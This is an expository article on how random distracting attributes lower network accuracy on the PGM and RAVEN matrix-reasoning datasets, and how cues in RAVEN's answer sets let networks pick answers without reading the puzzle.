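# Distracting features and shortcut learning in synthetic abstract-reasoning datasets

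## Matrix puzzles, irrelevant attributes and shortcuts

Synthetic abstract-reasoning datasets consist of visual puzzles that a computer program draws according to known rules. Researchers use them to test whether a neural network can learn a relation such as "one more each time" and apply it to new pictures. Most of these datasets imitate Raven's Progressive Matrices, a non-verbal intelligence test that John Raven introduced in the 1930s. Two faults in these datasets complicate the results. Some properties of the pictures vary at random, which makes the rule harder to find and lowers accuracy. Others happen to predict the right answer, so a network can score highly without using the rule.

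### The puzzle and the need for a generator

A matrix puzzle is a 3×3 grid of pictures with the bottom-right picture missing. The eight given pictures are called the context panels. The solver chooses the missing picture from an answer set, which usually has eight pictures, exactly one of them correct. Suppose the top row shows one, two and three black squares, the middle row two, three and four, and the bottom row four and five. The number of squares rises by one from left to right, so the missing picture has six. With eight choices, random guessing gives an accuracy of 12.5%, which is the chance level for this format.

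The test-taker never learns what makes a choice right. Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018) point out in *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* that one could in principle justify any of the candidates, and that in practice the right answer tends to be the one with the simplest justification. A generated puzzle has a firmer criterion, because a choice is correct if it agrees with the rule the program used to build the grid.

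Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices contain only sixty items, all handmade, which is too few for machine learning. In *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices*, Yang and Kunda (2023) describe how the demand for new items rose from hundreds to millions once researchers began to train networks on them. Researchers were already generating items before then. In 1986, Hornke and Habon hired university students to follow a written procedure by hand, choosing at random among fixed options at each step, and this produced 648 puzzles. In 2015, Wang and Su expressed the rules in first-order logic and used a program to make the choices. The program could also give random values to properties of the pictures that no rule governed, which made the puzzles much harder for the university students who tried them.

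A generator also lets the experimenter control the content of the puzzles. Because the program starts from an explicit list of relations and properties, a researcher can train a network on pictures in which quantity or size increases and test it on pictures in which only the darkness of the colour increases. Barrett and colleagues think that an intelligence test can't be used on a machine without this control. People can already spoil such a test by practising, because they learn tricks specific to it, and a network trained on a million examples has had far more practice than any person.

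### How PGM's generator works

Barrett and colleagues at DeepMind built the dataset Procedurally Generated Matrices (PGM). They write the hidden structure of a puzzle as a set of [relation, object, attribute] triples. An attribute is a property the generator controls, such as size or colour. The puzzle with the squares has the structure [progression, shape, number].

The program first samples between one and four triples. Each uses one of five relations. In a progression, the values increase strictly along a row or column. XOR, OR and AND are logical operations that compute the third panel from the first two. Under OR, for instance, the third panel has a shape in every position where either of the others has one. In a consistent union, the three panels draw their values from one common set, such as circle, square and triangle, in any order. Combining the five relations with two kinds of object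 and five attributes would give fifty triples, but only 29 make sense. For example, "vertical" and "diagonal" have no order, so they cannot form a progression.

| Object | Attribute | Possible values | Permitted relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Size | 10 sizes | All five |
| Shape | Colour | 10 shades of grey | All five |
| Shape | Type | 7, from circle to star | All five |
| Shape | Number | 0 to 9 | Progression, consistent union |
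| Shape | Position | 9 places in the panel | XOR, OR, AND |
| Line | Colour | 10 shades of grey | All five |
| Line | Type | 6, such as vertical or diamond | XOR, OR, AND, consistent union |

A puzzle never has rules for both number and position, because the positions of the shapes determine how many there are. Yang and Kunda worked from the program's description and output, without access to its code. At this stage, they add a choice of whether each rule runs along the rows or down the columns.

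Next the program picks values for the attributes that the triples govern. The relation restricts these values but usually leaves more than one option. A progression on number, for example, only has to rise, so it may run 1, 2, 3 or 2, 5, 6. A single structure can therefore produce many puzzles that look different but pose the same abstract problem.

The program must also set values for the remaining attributes. It can give each attribute a single value for the whole grid, so that all the shapes have the same size, for example, or it can let the attributes vary at random from panel to panel, as long as the random values do not form another rule. Barrett and colleagues call the second option the distracting setting and note that Raven's harder items contain the same kind of distraction.

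Three shades drawn at random from ten come out in strictly increasing order 12% of the time. Without a check for this condition, each such attribute would therefore show an accidental progression in both of the first two rows in about 1.4% of puzzles, and the solver would have good reason to expect another in the third row.

In the last step, the program converts the symbolic description into an image, and the networks receive each panel at 80 by 80 pixels.

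Barrett and colleagues illustrate the distracting setting with two puzzles that have the same structure, a consistent union on the colour of the shapes. In the second, the number and type of the shapes vary at random, as do the colour and type of the lines behind them. Colour matters for the shapes but not for the lines, so a solver has to judge whether an attribute is relevant separately for each kind of object. *A Unified View of Abstract Visual Reasoning Problems* (2024) reproduces a PGM puzzle with the roles exchanged, where OR governs the colour of the lines, and the shapes on top of them follow no rule and only make the task harder. In an example from Małkiński and Mańdziuk's *A Review of Emerging Research Directions in Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2022), both the rule and the noise involve shapes. The positions of the triangles obey AND, while circles clutter the background.

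The eight versions of PGM differ in what the test puzzles contain that the training puzzles lack. Each version has 1.2 million puzzles for training, 20,000 for validation and 200,000 for testing. Barrett and colleagues chose not to give a human baseline because people don't see a million worked examples before taking such tests. They report that in informal trials, participants with a lot of experience of these tests could score above 80%, while those with no experience often failed every question.

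### RAVEN

The other dataset used in most of this research is RAVEN, which Chi Zhang and colleagues released in 2019. It is far smaller. *Deep Learning Methods for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2022) lists 42,000 puzzles for training and 14,000 each for validation and testing. RAVEN's pictures are more varied in arrangement, with seven layouts: one object in the centre, a 2×2 grid, a 3×3 grid, two parts side by side, two parts one above the other, an object inside a larger one, and a 2×2 grid inside a larger object.

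RAVEN's rules always run along the rows, and there are four kinds. An attribute can stay constant within a row, change by a fixed step from one panel to the next, or follow arithmetic, so that its value in the third panel is the sum or difference of its values in the first two. In the fourth kind, called "distribute three", the same three values appear in each row in a shifted order. The rules apply to number, position, type, size and colour.

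Małkiński and Mańdziuk count an average of 6.29 rules per RAVEN puzzle and 1.37 per PGM puzzle. The RAVEN figure follows from how its generator works. Yang and Kunda report from the source code that each part of a layout gets four rules: one for number or position, and one each for type, size and colour. Three of the layouts have one part and four have two, so the average is (3 × 4 + 4 × 8) / 7, or 6.29.

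The gap between the two datasets is partly due to how they count rules, though. RAVEN counts "Constant" as a rule, while PGM has no such relation and treats an attribute that never changes as having no rule. A RAVEN puzzle with many rules may therefore require the solver to notice little more than that several attributes stay the same.

RAVEN's generator assigns no rule to two attributes, orientation (the angle at which an object appears) and uniformity (whether the objects within a panel look alike). Yang and Kunda class both as distracting attributes. In *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?*, Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025) object that neither adds any noise. They argue that the values of these attributes still always conform to one of RAVEN's rules, and illustrate this with a puzzle in which orientation follows the constant rule.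 They also argue that these attributes cannot mislead because they do not favour one answer choice over another.

The two accounts may well be compatible, since a program can keep one angle along a row without assigning a rule to orientation. But if Camposampiero and colleagues are right, orientation does not vary at random across the puzzle as PGM's ungoverned attributes do, and accuracy on RAVEN is weak evidence of how well a network handles irrelevant variation. On either account, orientation never matters in RAVEN, so a network could learn to ignore it in every puzzle. No attribute can be ignored throughout PGM, because the colour of the shapes, for example, can carry the rule in one puzzle and be noise in the next. The network therefore has to work out which attributes matter in each puzzle.

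### Hiding the rule and bypassing it

A distracting attribute is one that no rule governs and that varies at random across the puzzle. In the earlier puzzle with the squares, for example, the squares of each panel could be coloured in a random shade of grey. The shades would have no bearing on which choice is correct. The squares could still be counted, so the puzzle would keep all the information needed to solve it.

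Irrelevant attributes make a puzzle harder because they give the solver more false hypotheses to rule out. If the top row happens to run from light to dark, the solver may suspect a progression in colour and must check the second row to rule it out. *Abstract Reasoning with Distracting Features* (Zheng, Zha and Wei, 2019) attributes the difficulty to this need to reject false hypotheses using counter-evidence before reaching the true one. During ordinary training, a network is at a disadvantage compared with a person solving a single puzzle. Its only feedback is which of the eight choices was correct, and from this it must work out both what the relations are and which attributes they apply to.

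A shortcut is a way of getting the right answer on the dataset without using the intended relation. The term comes from a wider literature, in which *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. Its toy example is a small network that learns to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but falls to random guessing when the experimenters break the link between object and position, because it had learned only where the objects were. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the training pictures fit a rule based on shape and a rule based on position equally well.

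The same article distinguishes shortcut features from uninformative ones. A network that answered "star" whenever it found a white pixel would do badly even on its training data, since moons have white pixels too. The random greys in the matrix puzzle are uninformative in the same way. But if the generator mistakenly always made the correct choice the darkest of the eight, a network could solve every puzzle in the dataset by picking the darkest choice, without counting or looking at the context panels. The intended rule doesn't mention colour in either case, but in the second case colour is correlated with the answer. The original RAVEN turned out to have a shortcut of this kind in the makeup of its answer sets.

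*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) defines a feature's predictivity as the probability that the feature alone gives the right label. A useless feature has a predictivity of 0.5 in the paper's two-class problems; with eight answer choices, the equivalent would be 0.125. A distracting attribute has a predictivity at this chance level, while a cue that can serve as a shortcut has a higher one.

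They distinguish a feature's predictivity from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract the feature from its input. In one of their experiments, the intended feature was right 90% of the time and the rival feature 85%, but they had made the rival's signal 64 times as strong. The networks relied on the rival more than a statistically optimal classifier would have, so a cue can displace the rule without being perfect. It is reasonable to expect the same with matrix puzzles, where the shade of a choice is visible in one picture but a progression can be found only by comparing several.

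The field's terminology is not settled. Hermann and colleagues treat "spurious" and "shortcut" as near-synonyms, whereas Barrett and colleagues use "spurious" for a rule that the random values happen to follow by chance. Camposampiero and colleagues call random attributes that contribute nothing to the answer "confounding attributes", although a confounder in statistics really does correlate with the outcome, which makes it closer to a shortcut.

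Confusing the two faults matters because they distort scores in opposite directions. Distracting attributes can lower the score of a network that could apply the rule but fails to find the relevant attribute. A shortcut can raise a score by letting the network solve puzzles without applying the rule. A dataset can have both faults, so an accuracy of 60% could reflect both puzzles that the network solved through the shortcut and puzzles that it failed because of the distracting attributes.

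Distracting attributes and shortcuts also need different remedies. Holding the irrelevant attributes constant in the context panels makes the rule easier to see but doesn't remove a cue in the answer set. Redesigning the answer set removes the cue, but the irrelevant attributes still vary. Randomising an attribute is a good way to stop it from predicting the answer. Geirhos and colleagues observe, for example, that a rule that tells stars from moons by counting white pixels fails once the experimenter randomises the size of the objects. But randomising also adds a distraction, because an attribute that varies at random and follows no rule is distracting by definition.

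## Experiments that add or remove irrelevant attributes

To measure how much distracting attributes lower a network's accuracy, a researcher can generate two sets of puzzles with the same rules, vary the irrelevant attributes in only one set, and compare the network's accuracy on the two. Barrett and colleagues made this comparison on PGM with the Wild Relation Network (WReN), the best of the networks they had tried.

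### How WReN scores a choice

WReN takes one answer choice at a time and puts it together with the eight context panels. A small image-processing network turns each of these nine pictures into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds a label for the panel's place in the grid. WReN then computes a score for choice *k*:

*s*ₖ = *f* ( Σ *g*(*y*, *z*) ), where *y* and *z* range over {*x*₁, …, *x*₈, *c*ₖ}

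The *x*'s are the vectors of the context panels, and *c*ₖ is the vector of the choice. Both *g* and *f* are small trained neural networks. *g* takes two panels and produces a vector that describes how they relate. WReN adds up these vectors for all the pairs, and *f* turns the total into a single score. WReN does this for each of the eight choices and picks the one with the highest score.

Nine panels make 36 pairs. Of these, 28 are pairs of context panels, which hold the evidence for a rule, and eight pair the choice with a context panel. A progression or an XOR involves a whole row of three panels, but each comparison covers only two, so *f* has to reconstruct the rule from a sum of two-panel results.

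On the neutral version of PGM, where training and test puzzles can have any of the permitted rules, WReN reached a test accuracy of 62.6%. ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network that received all sixteen pictures at once, reached 42.0%. Part of WReN's lead could come from scoring each choice with the context but without access to the other choices. To test this, Barrett and colleagues built a ResNet that scores choices the same way, and it reached 48.0%. Most of the lead must therefore come from something else, and WReN's pairwise comparisons are the obvious candidate.

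### Removing distracting attributes from PGM

When Barrett and colleagues removed the distracting attributes from the puzzles, WReN's test accuracy rose from 62.6% to 78.3%, which cut its test error by about two fifths. Its validation accuracy rose from 63.0% to 79.3%. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the sampling error is about 0.1 percentage points on a test set of PGM's usual size, 200,000 puzzles.

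Both conditions used the same kinds of rules, and the distractors removed no information needed to apply them, so the irrelevant variation seems to have caused the drop in accuracy. It doesn't explain all of WReN's errors, however, because the network also failed on more than a fifth of the puzzles without distractors.

Barrett and colleagues do not specify whether they retrained WReN on the simpler puzzles or only tested it on them. The result shows that a network learns the rules better from puzzles without distractors if they retrained it, but only that a network trained with distractors makes fewer mistakes without them if they did not. They also do not report how a context-blind model, which receives only the answer choices, scores on the puzzles without distractors. Holding attributes constant changes the answer choices as well as the context panels, so it could also have changed how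 easily a model can identify the correct answer from the choices alone. WReN scores each choice separately and cannot compare them with one another, which limits this risk but does not rule it out.

### How random values imitate a rule

Random values can suggest a false hypothesis by chance. Four of PGM's attributes have ten possible values each: the size, colour and number of the shapes, and the colour of the lines. If a puzzle's only rule concerns the type of the lines, and each panel gets random values of these four attributes, independently and with equal probabilities, then each attribute has a 0.12 probability of rising strictly along a given row. As in the earlier example with shades, this is because 120 of the 1,000 possible sequences are in rising order.

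In about 40% of puzzles (1 − 0.88⁴), at least one of the four irrelevant attributes rises along the top row and so seems to follow a progression. The middle row rules out most of these coincidences, because a given attribute rises in both complete rows only 1.44% of the time. At least one of the four still does so in about 6% of puzzles (1 − 0.9856⁴). PGM's rules can also run down the columns, and a solver that checks columns as well as rows will find a false progression in about 11% of puzzles.

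PGM's generator excludes accidental rules that hold across the puzzle, so the network should not encounter them. Partial coincidences remain, because the generator allows a shade to rise in the top row and fall in the middle row.

A consistent union, in which the rows share one set of values, is harder to rule out than a progression. Any three values form a set, so the top row alone cannot rule it out. The solver has to consider a consistent union for every attribute that varies until the middle row contains a value outside the set.

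The calculation assumes a solver that checks hypotheses one by one, which a trained network may not do. It still suggests why pairwise comparisons do little to rule out irrelevant attributes. When two values are drawn at random from ten, the second is higher than the first 45% of the time, so WReN can identify an attribute as irrelevant only after *f* has combined the results of several comparisons.

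### Changing the number of distracting attributes

In one experiment, Zheng and colleagues gave every puzzle the same number of distracting attributes, and accuracy fell as they raised that number. This trend is stronger evidence that distractors reduce accuracy than a comparison of only two datasets, one with distractors and one without.

In another experiment, they kept the mean at one distracting attribute per puzzle and increased what they call the "divergence", which probably means the spread in the number of distractors from puzzle to puzzle. Accuracy fell again. This result is less obvious, because a larger spread also produces more puzzles with no distractors. Suppose half the puzzles have none and half have two. If each distractor lowered accuracy by the same amount, average accuracy would be the same as if every puzzle had one. So either the second distractor lowers accuracy more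 than the first, or the mixture itself makes learning harder, for instance because the network can't learn a fixed set of attributes to ignore. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

### Two rules, with and without a distractor

The most informative experiment by Zheng and colleagues uses four small datasets that they generated using PGM's rules. Every puzzle has an AND relation on its shapes. In two of the datasets, the relation governs the shapes' type, so the third panel has the types that the first two share. In the other two, it governs their size. One dataset in each pair has no distractor. In the other, the attribute that the relation doesn't govern (size in the type puzzles, type in the size puzzles) varies at random.

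They trained their own model, the Logic Embedding Network, on these datasets separately, one after another, or mixed together. The network resembles WReN but compares panels in threes. The table gives its test accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Without distractors | With distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Type puzzles only | 74.2 | 52.5 |
| Size puzzles only | 60.2 | 64.5 |
| Size, then type | 79.5 | 58.4 |
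| Type, then size | 77.5 | 65.9 |
| Both mixed | 81.0 | 58.2 |
| Type, size, then mixed | 81.8 | 61.0 |
| Type, size, type, then mixed | 81.5 | 59.6 |
| Size, type, size, then mixed | 81.3 | 62.1 |
| Proportions chosen by a second network, the "teacher" | 82.1 | 67.6 |

Mixing the two kinds of puzzle in training helps only when there are no distractors. Without distractors, mixed training gives 81.0%, which is higher than either dataset gives alone and almost 14 points above their average of 67.2%. With distractors, it gives 58.2%, almost exactly the average of the two separate results, 58.5%.

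This may be because of how the datasets are built. Without distractors, only the attribute that carries the rule varies in a puzzle, whereas with distractors both type and size vary. A network trained only on type puzzles with distractors can still learn to ignore size, because size never matters in those puzzles. Once size puzzles are added to the training data, the network has to work out for each puzzle which attribute follows the AND relation. Mixed training with distractors is therefore harder than training on either dataset alone, which could cancel out the benefit of more varied examples.

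Distractors did not always lower accuracy in the separate results. Random sizes lowered accuracy on the type puzzles from 74.2% to 52.5%, but accuracy on the size puzzles was higher with random types (64.5%) than without them (60.2%). Zheng and colleagues do not discuss this anomaly. A possible explanation is that a random size can make a shape so small that its type is hard to recognise, whereas a random type leaves the size about as visible as before.

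Training order had little effect without distractors. The four schedules that end in mixed training, counting the one that consists of nothing else, all lie between 81.0% and 81.8%. With distractors they range from 58.2% to 62.1%. The two schedules that never mix the datasets also differ more with distractors, by 7.5 points (58.4% and 65.9%) against 2.0 points without. (For one schedule with distractors, the published table lists a type dataset without distractors as the third stage. This is probably a misprint.)

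Zheng and colleagues conclude that order matters when distractors are present, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that mixed training stops helping. They do not specify which test puzzles each figure refers to. If the network was tested on the kind of puzzle it had trained on last, much of the 7.5-point difference would arise because the size puzzles were easier for it in this condition. They also report neither the sizes of the four datasets nor any repeated runs. With 1,000 test puzzles, for example, the difference between two accuracies near 60% would have a standard error of about 2.2 points from sampling alone, so a range of 3.9 points across four schedules could be noise. The difference between 81.0% and 58.2% is far too large to be noise. Re-running the study would settle the question, but the PGM part of the released code is listed as still to do.

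In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2019), which accepted the paper, one reviewer asked how the researchers could be sure that their gain came from reducing the effect of distractors, since a well-chosen training order might help with any data. The table provides a partial answer. Compared with plain mixed training, the teacher added 1.1 points without distractors and 9.4 points with them. There was more room for improvement with distractors, but the teacher also removed a larger share of the errors, 22% compared with 6%. The paper reports a gain of 15.1 points, which is less useful because it compares the teacher's result with training on the type puzzles alone, the lowest score in the table.

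### Removing random variation from RAVEN's grids

Shi, Li and Xue (2024) made a similar comparison on RAVEN in *Towards Generative Abstract Reasoning*. In RAVEN's three grid layouts, a panel can hold several objects, and their colours and angles can vary at random. In one of the paper's examples, a panel is correct if it contains two pentagons of the right size, whatever their colour, angle and position. Shi and colleagues generated new versions of these layouts that removed the random variation in the objects' attributes but kept it in their positions.

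The RAISE network generates the missing picture and then selects the choice closest to it. It trains without the answer sets, so it cannot have learned a shortcut from them. With labels stating the rule each attribute follows for all of its training puzzles, it scored 68.2% on the original 2×2 grid puzzles and 77.7% on the 3×3 ones. Without the random attributes, it reached high accuracy on all three grid layouts with labels for only 20% of the puzzles. This suggests that the random attributes had been a serious obstacle. The greater number of objects in a grid cannot explain the difference, because the layout stayed the same.

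Random attributes may reduce the accuracy of a network that generates its answer more than that of one that only scores choices. If the colours of the pentagons are random, many pictures are correct, and the network cannot predict which of them the dataset contains. Shi and colleagues suggest that answer sets would give clearer guidance during training and so reduce the effect of the noise. However, WReN was trained with answer sets and still lost almost 16 points on PGM.

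Some of RAVEN's random variation is harmless. Shi and colleagues describe the objects' angle as noise in the layouts without a grid too, where it can either stay the same along a row or change at random. This agrees better with Yang and Kunda's description of orientation as a distracting attribute than with Camposampiero and colleagues' objection that it adds no noise. RAISE still scored 99.2% on the layout with a single central object. One irrelevant attribute that never carries a rule seems easy to ignore, at least when there is only one object.

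### Perception, rule search and the number of examples

Together, the experiments on PGM and RAVEN provide good evidence that irrelevant variation reduces accuracy, but they don't show how. A network might fail to recognise the relevant values when other properties of the picture change, or it might recognise them but fail to work out which attribute follows a rule. It might also be capable of learning to do both but have had too few training puzzles.

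Some of WReN's results suggest that it had trouble with perception. Among puzzles with a single rule, it solved 80.1% of those about the number of shapes but only 26.4% of those about their size, and Barrett and colleagues infer that it struggled with fine differences in size. Two other versions of PGM, designed to test generalisation, use only five of the ten sizes and shades in their training puzzles. On validation puzzles with the same restriction, WReN scored 79.0% when the five were every second value, which doubles the gap between neighbouring values, and 69.3% when they were the lower half of the range. With all ten values it scored 63.0%, so spacing out the sizes and shades went with about as large a gain as removing the distractors did.

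Barrett and colleagues trained another copy of WReN to name the relations, objects and attributes in each puzzle as well as choose an answer. Its test accuracy was 76.9%, compared with 62.6% without this extra training, although the distractors were still there. The pictures were no clearer than before, so much of the original difficulty must have been in learning what to look for from the correct choice alone. When this network named the relations correctly, it solved 86.8% of the puzzles, and when it did not, it solved 32.1%. For attributes, the figures were 79.5% and 49.0%. The larger gap for relations may suggest that picking out the relevant attribute was not the main obstacle. But these are only correlations, since a puzzle that is hard for some other reason could lead to errors in both the labels and the answer.

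Distracting attributes also hampered the 24 people who tried the puzzles in Wang and Su's *Automatic Generation of Raven's Progressive Matrices* (2015). Adults recognise simple shapes easily and don't need a million examples, so they probably struggled to find the rule. Networks may fail for a different reason.

The number of examples is the hardest factor to assess, because neither Barrett and colleagues nor Zheng and colleagues report how accuracy changes with the amount of training data. It may still matter because random backgrounds are far more numerous than constant ones. The four ten-valued attributes can form 10⁴ different backgrounds if they stay constant within a puzzle, but 10³⁶ if they vary independently over nine panels. PGM's 1.2 million training puzzles could cover the constant backgrounds many times over but only a minute fraction of the random ones, so a network trained on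 random backgrounds has to learn to ignore combinations that were not in its training data.

To separate the three explanations, researchers would need to change one factor at a time, with and without distractors. They could supply the attribute values as symbols, so that the network does not have to recognise them in a picture, or give it ten times as many puzzles, and measure whether the gap between the two conditions shrinks. They could also intervene inside the network, as *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025) does by blocking a model's attention to the words that describe distractors.

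## Models that see only the answer choices

To check whether an answer set contains a shortcut, researchers train a network on the eight choices alone. This context-blind model has no rows or columns from which to infer a rule, so any accuracy reliably above chance (12.5%) must come from the answer set.

### A weak cue in PGM

Barrett and colleagues ran this test on PGM with a ResNet-50, which reached 22.4% accuracy. This is well above the 12.5% expected by chance, so the answer sets contain a weak cue. A solver would get a similar score by ruling out three or four of the seven wrong choices in each puzzle and guessing among the rest.

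The context-blind model's score makes the lowest scores on PGM less impressive. A simple convolutional network that received all sixteen pictures reached 33.0%, which is 20.5 points above chance but only 10.6 points above the context-blind model. WReN's 62.6% is too high to be explained by cues in the answer choices alone.

The strength of the cue depends on the rule. The table gives accuracy in per cent on puzzles with a single rule.

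| Rule or object | Context-blind ResNet | WReN, with context |
|---|---|---|
| OR | 30.1 | 64.7 |
| Consistent union | 28.0 | 60.1 |
| XOR | 20.2 | 53.2 |
| AND | 17.2 | 63.2 |
| Progression | 15.7 | 55.4 |
| Any rule on lines | 27.5 | 78.3 |
| Any rule on shapes | 18.6 | 46.2 |

Barrett and colleagues do not explain this spread. Under OR, the correct panel combines everything in the two panels before it, so it may tend to be one of the fullest choices. But by the same reasoning, the correct panel under AND should tend to be one of the emptiest, and the context-blind model did little better than chance on AND. WReN does not seem to depend much on the cue, whatever it is, since its accuracy is almost the same on OR and AND.

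Benny, Pekar and Wolf (2020), in *Scale-Localized Abstract Reasoning*, repeated the test with a different ResNet and got 18.6%. The model scored 33.8% when all the rules concerned lines and 14.7% when they all concerned shapes. They consider a score slightly above chance acceptable, because the wrong choices have to resemble the right one to be a challenge, which makes it hard to avoid all cues.

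The score also depends on how the network is trained. When Barrett and colleagues trained the context-blind ResNet to name the rules as well as choose an answer, its accuracy fell from 22.4% to 13.5% on the same answer sets. The network had no context to infer the rules from, so the extra task probably made the weak signal from the choices harder to learn. A score near chance therefore does not prove that an answer set is free of cues.

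### Solving RAVEN without the question

RAVEN was released without a context-blind test. Spratley, Ehinger and Miller suspected a problem while retraining a ResNet on the dataset. In *A Closer Look at Generalisation in RAVEN* (2020), they trained a network on the answer choices alone, and it averaged above 90% across the seven layouts.

Other researchers found the same fault at about the same time. *Stratified Rule-Aware Network for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Hu, Ma and colleagues, 2020) tested a ResNet and CoPINet, a network that compares the answer choices. *The Scattering Compositional Learner* (Wu, Grosse and colleagues, 2020) also tested CoPINet. The table compares percentage accuracy on RAVEN with and without the context panels.

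| Network | Tested by | Choices only | Choices and context |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Hu and colleagues | 71.9 | 53.4 |
| ResNet | Benny and colleagues | 80.2 | 72.5 |
| CoPINet | Hu and colleagues | 94.2 | 91.4 |
| CoPINet | Wu and colleagues | 95.0 | 91.4 |

In all four comparisons, the network did better without the question. This may be because a network that relies on the answer choices must learn to ignore the eight context panels.

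Spratley and colleagues also found that a network could learn the shortcut on one layout and use it on another. This casts doubt on earlier tests of generalisation in which researchers trained a network on one RAVEN layout and tested it on a different one, because the network could have done well just by using the shortcut on both.

### How the wrong choices reveal the right one

RAVEN's generator makes each wrong choice by changing one attribute of the correct answer. Its creators, quoted by Spratley and colleagues, said that this saves computation and makes the puzzles harder. It does make them harder for a solver who reasons from the context, because that solver can reject a wrong choice only by finding the one rule it breaks. But the method has a fault that appears when a solver compares the choices with one another.

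In an example from Hu and colleagues, the correct answer is a black pentagon. Two of the wrong choices differ from it in shape, two in size and three in colour.

| Type of choice | Number of choices | Correct shape | Correct size | Correct colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Different shape | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Different size | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Different colour | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
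| Total | 8 | 6 | 6 | 5 |

The correct shape and size each appear in six of the eight choices, and the correct colour appears in five. A solver can find the answer by picking the choice that has the most common shape, size and colour, because every other choice lacks one of the three.

The trick also works with other numbers. If *k* of the wrong choices change the shape, the correct shape appears 8 − *k* times. Each wrong shape appears only once, because those *k* choices match the correct answer in everything else, and any two with the same shape would be identical. The correct shape is therefore the most common one unless all seven wrong choices change the shape, and in that case the size and colour never vary.

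Hu and colleagues also represent the answer set as a graph, with a line between any two choices that differ in only one attribute. The correct answer is always at the centre, with lines to all seven others. In the example with the pentagon, each choice that differs from the correct answer in colour has three lines, and each that differs in shape or size has two.

Benny and colleagues illustrate the fault with a history quiz that asks when and where the Declaration of the Rights of Man was published. The choices are August 1789 in France, November 1789 in France, August 1784 in France, and August 1789 in Italy. Someone who knows no history can pick the first because it combines the most common month, year and country, each of which appears in three of the four answers. Adding more wrong answers of this kind would make the most common values stand out more, although extra choices usually make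 guessing harder.

Drawing the wrong choices at random removes the cue but makes the puzzles too easy, because working out one attribute of the answer can be enough to rule out every wrong choice. Benny and colleagues tested this on RAVEN, drawing wrong choices at random from the same layout as the correct one. The accuracy of a ResNet that saw only the choices fell to 13.1%, but a ResNet that scored each choice with the context reached 82.9%, compared with 40.4% on the original answer sets.

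### CoPINet's contrast module

In *Learning Perceptual Inference by Contrasting*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019) based the design of CoPINet on psychological research that found people learn a concept more easily when they compare examples. CoPINet scored 91.4% on RAVEN, while people scored 84.4%.

CoPINet puts each choice in the empty cell in turn, which gives eight completed grids. It extracts features from the panels of each grid and adds them up along the rows and columns. The contrast module then compares the grids:

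contrast(*F*ₖ) = *F*ₖ − *h*(*F*₁ + *F*₂ + … + *F*₈)

*F*ₖ is the features of the grid completed with choice *k*, and *h* is a trained function that summarises what the eight grids have in common. Subtracting this summary from *F*ₖ leaves what distinguishes choice *k* from the others. CoPINet alternates contrast modules, which perform this subtraction, with ordinary processing layers, and finally scores each choice. A separate branch receives only the context panels, predicts a rule for each attribute and passes its predictions to the contrast modules.

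The eight grids share the same context panels and differ only in the choice, so the module compares the choices. Suppose that a feature is 1 for a pentagon and 0 for any other shape, and that *h* learns to compute the average. In the example with the pentagon, the module subtracts an average of 0.75, which leaves 0.25 for each of the six pentagons and −0.75 for each of the two other shapes. With similar features for size and colour, the distances from the average add up to 0.875 for the correct answer, 1.125 for a choice with a different colour, and 1.375 for one with a different shape or size. The later layers can then find the correct answer by favouring the choice closest to the average, whatever the rule is.

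Zhang and colleagues tested the comparison module by removing it from a simplified CoPINet that had no branch for guessing the rules from the context and used a standard training objective. Accuracy fell from 86.2% to 20.8% on RAVEN, but only from 51.0% to 42.1% on PGM, where the answer choices reveal much less about which one is correct. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit comparison is arguably a crucial factor in machine reasoning. But if the module mainly helped with reasoning, it is hard to see why removing it would lower accuracy seven times as much on RAVEN. The rule-guessing branch added only 1.4 points on RAVEN.

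CoPINet also learned RAVEN from very few examples, reaching 57.7% accuracy after training on 1,316 puzzles. On PGM, it reached 15.5% with 1,172 puzzles and only 32.4% with 75,000. Zhang and colleagues presented the RAVEN result as a step towards learning as efficiently as humans do. A shortcut that only requires comparing the answer choices would also take few examples to learn. But the two datasets differ in other ways, including PGM's distracting attributes, so the difference in accuracy is only suggestive evidence of a shortcut.

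### Higher scores on harder layouts

The results on individual layouts had been odd from the start. The table gives accuracy in per cent, as Zhang and colleagues report it.

| Layout | People | ResNet | CoPINet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object in the centre | 95.5 | 52.8 | 95.1 |
| 2×2 grid | 81.8 | 41.9 | 77.5 |
| 3×3 grid | 79.6 | 44.3 | 78.9 |
| Two parts side by side | 86.4 | 58.8 | 99.1 |
| Two parts one above the other | 81.8 | 60.2 | 99.7 |
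| Object inside a larger one | 86.4 | 63.2 | 98.5 |
| 2×2 grid inside a larger object | 81.8 | 53.1 | 91.4 |

People did best on puzzles with a single object, but both networks did better with two objects, even though those puzzles have twice as many rules. The networks also did slightly better on the 3×3 grid than on the 2×2 grid, and much better on the 2×2 grid when it was inside another shape. Spratley and colleagues noticed the same pattern in the results published with RAVEN and called for an explanation. Zhang and colleagues took CoPINet's high scores on layouts with several parts as a sign that its contrast mechanism was efficient.

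The shortcut may explain part of the pattern. A single object has three attributes that the generator can change: shape, size and colour. If seven changes fall on three attributes, the correct value of each appears on average in 5.7 of the eight choices (8 − 7/3). With two objects, and so six attributes, the average rises to 6.8 (8 − 7/6). Adding an object therefore makes the most common values easier to identify for a solver that compares the choices, even though it makes the puzzle harder for one that looks for rules. The grids may score lower because the colours and angles of their objects can vary at random, which makes the common values harder to recognise. This account doesn't explain the small advantage of the 3×3 grid over the 2×2 grid.

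### Scoring each choice separately

Spratley and colleagues recommend that networks tested on the original RAVEN score each choice separately, as WReN does. Such a network gives a completed grid the same score whatever the other seven choices are, so it cannot pick an answer by finding the most common shape or other feature among the choices.

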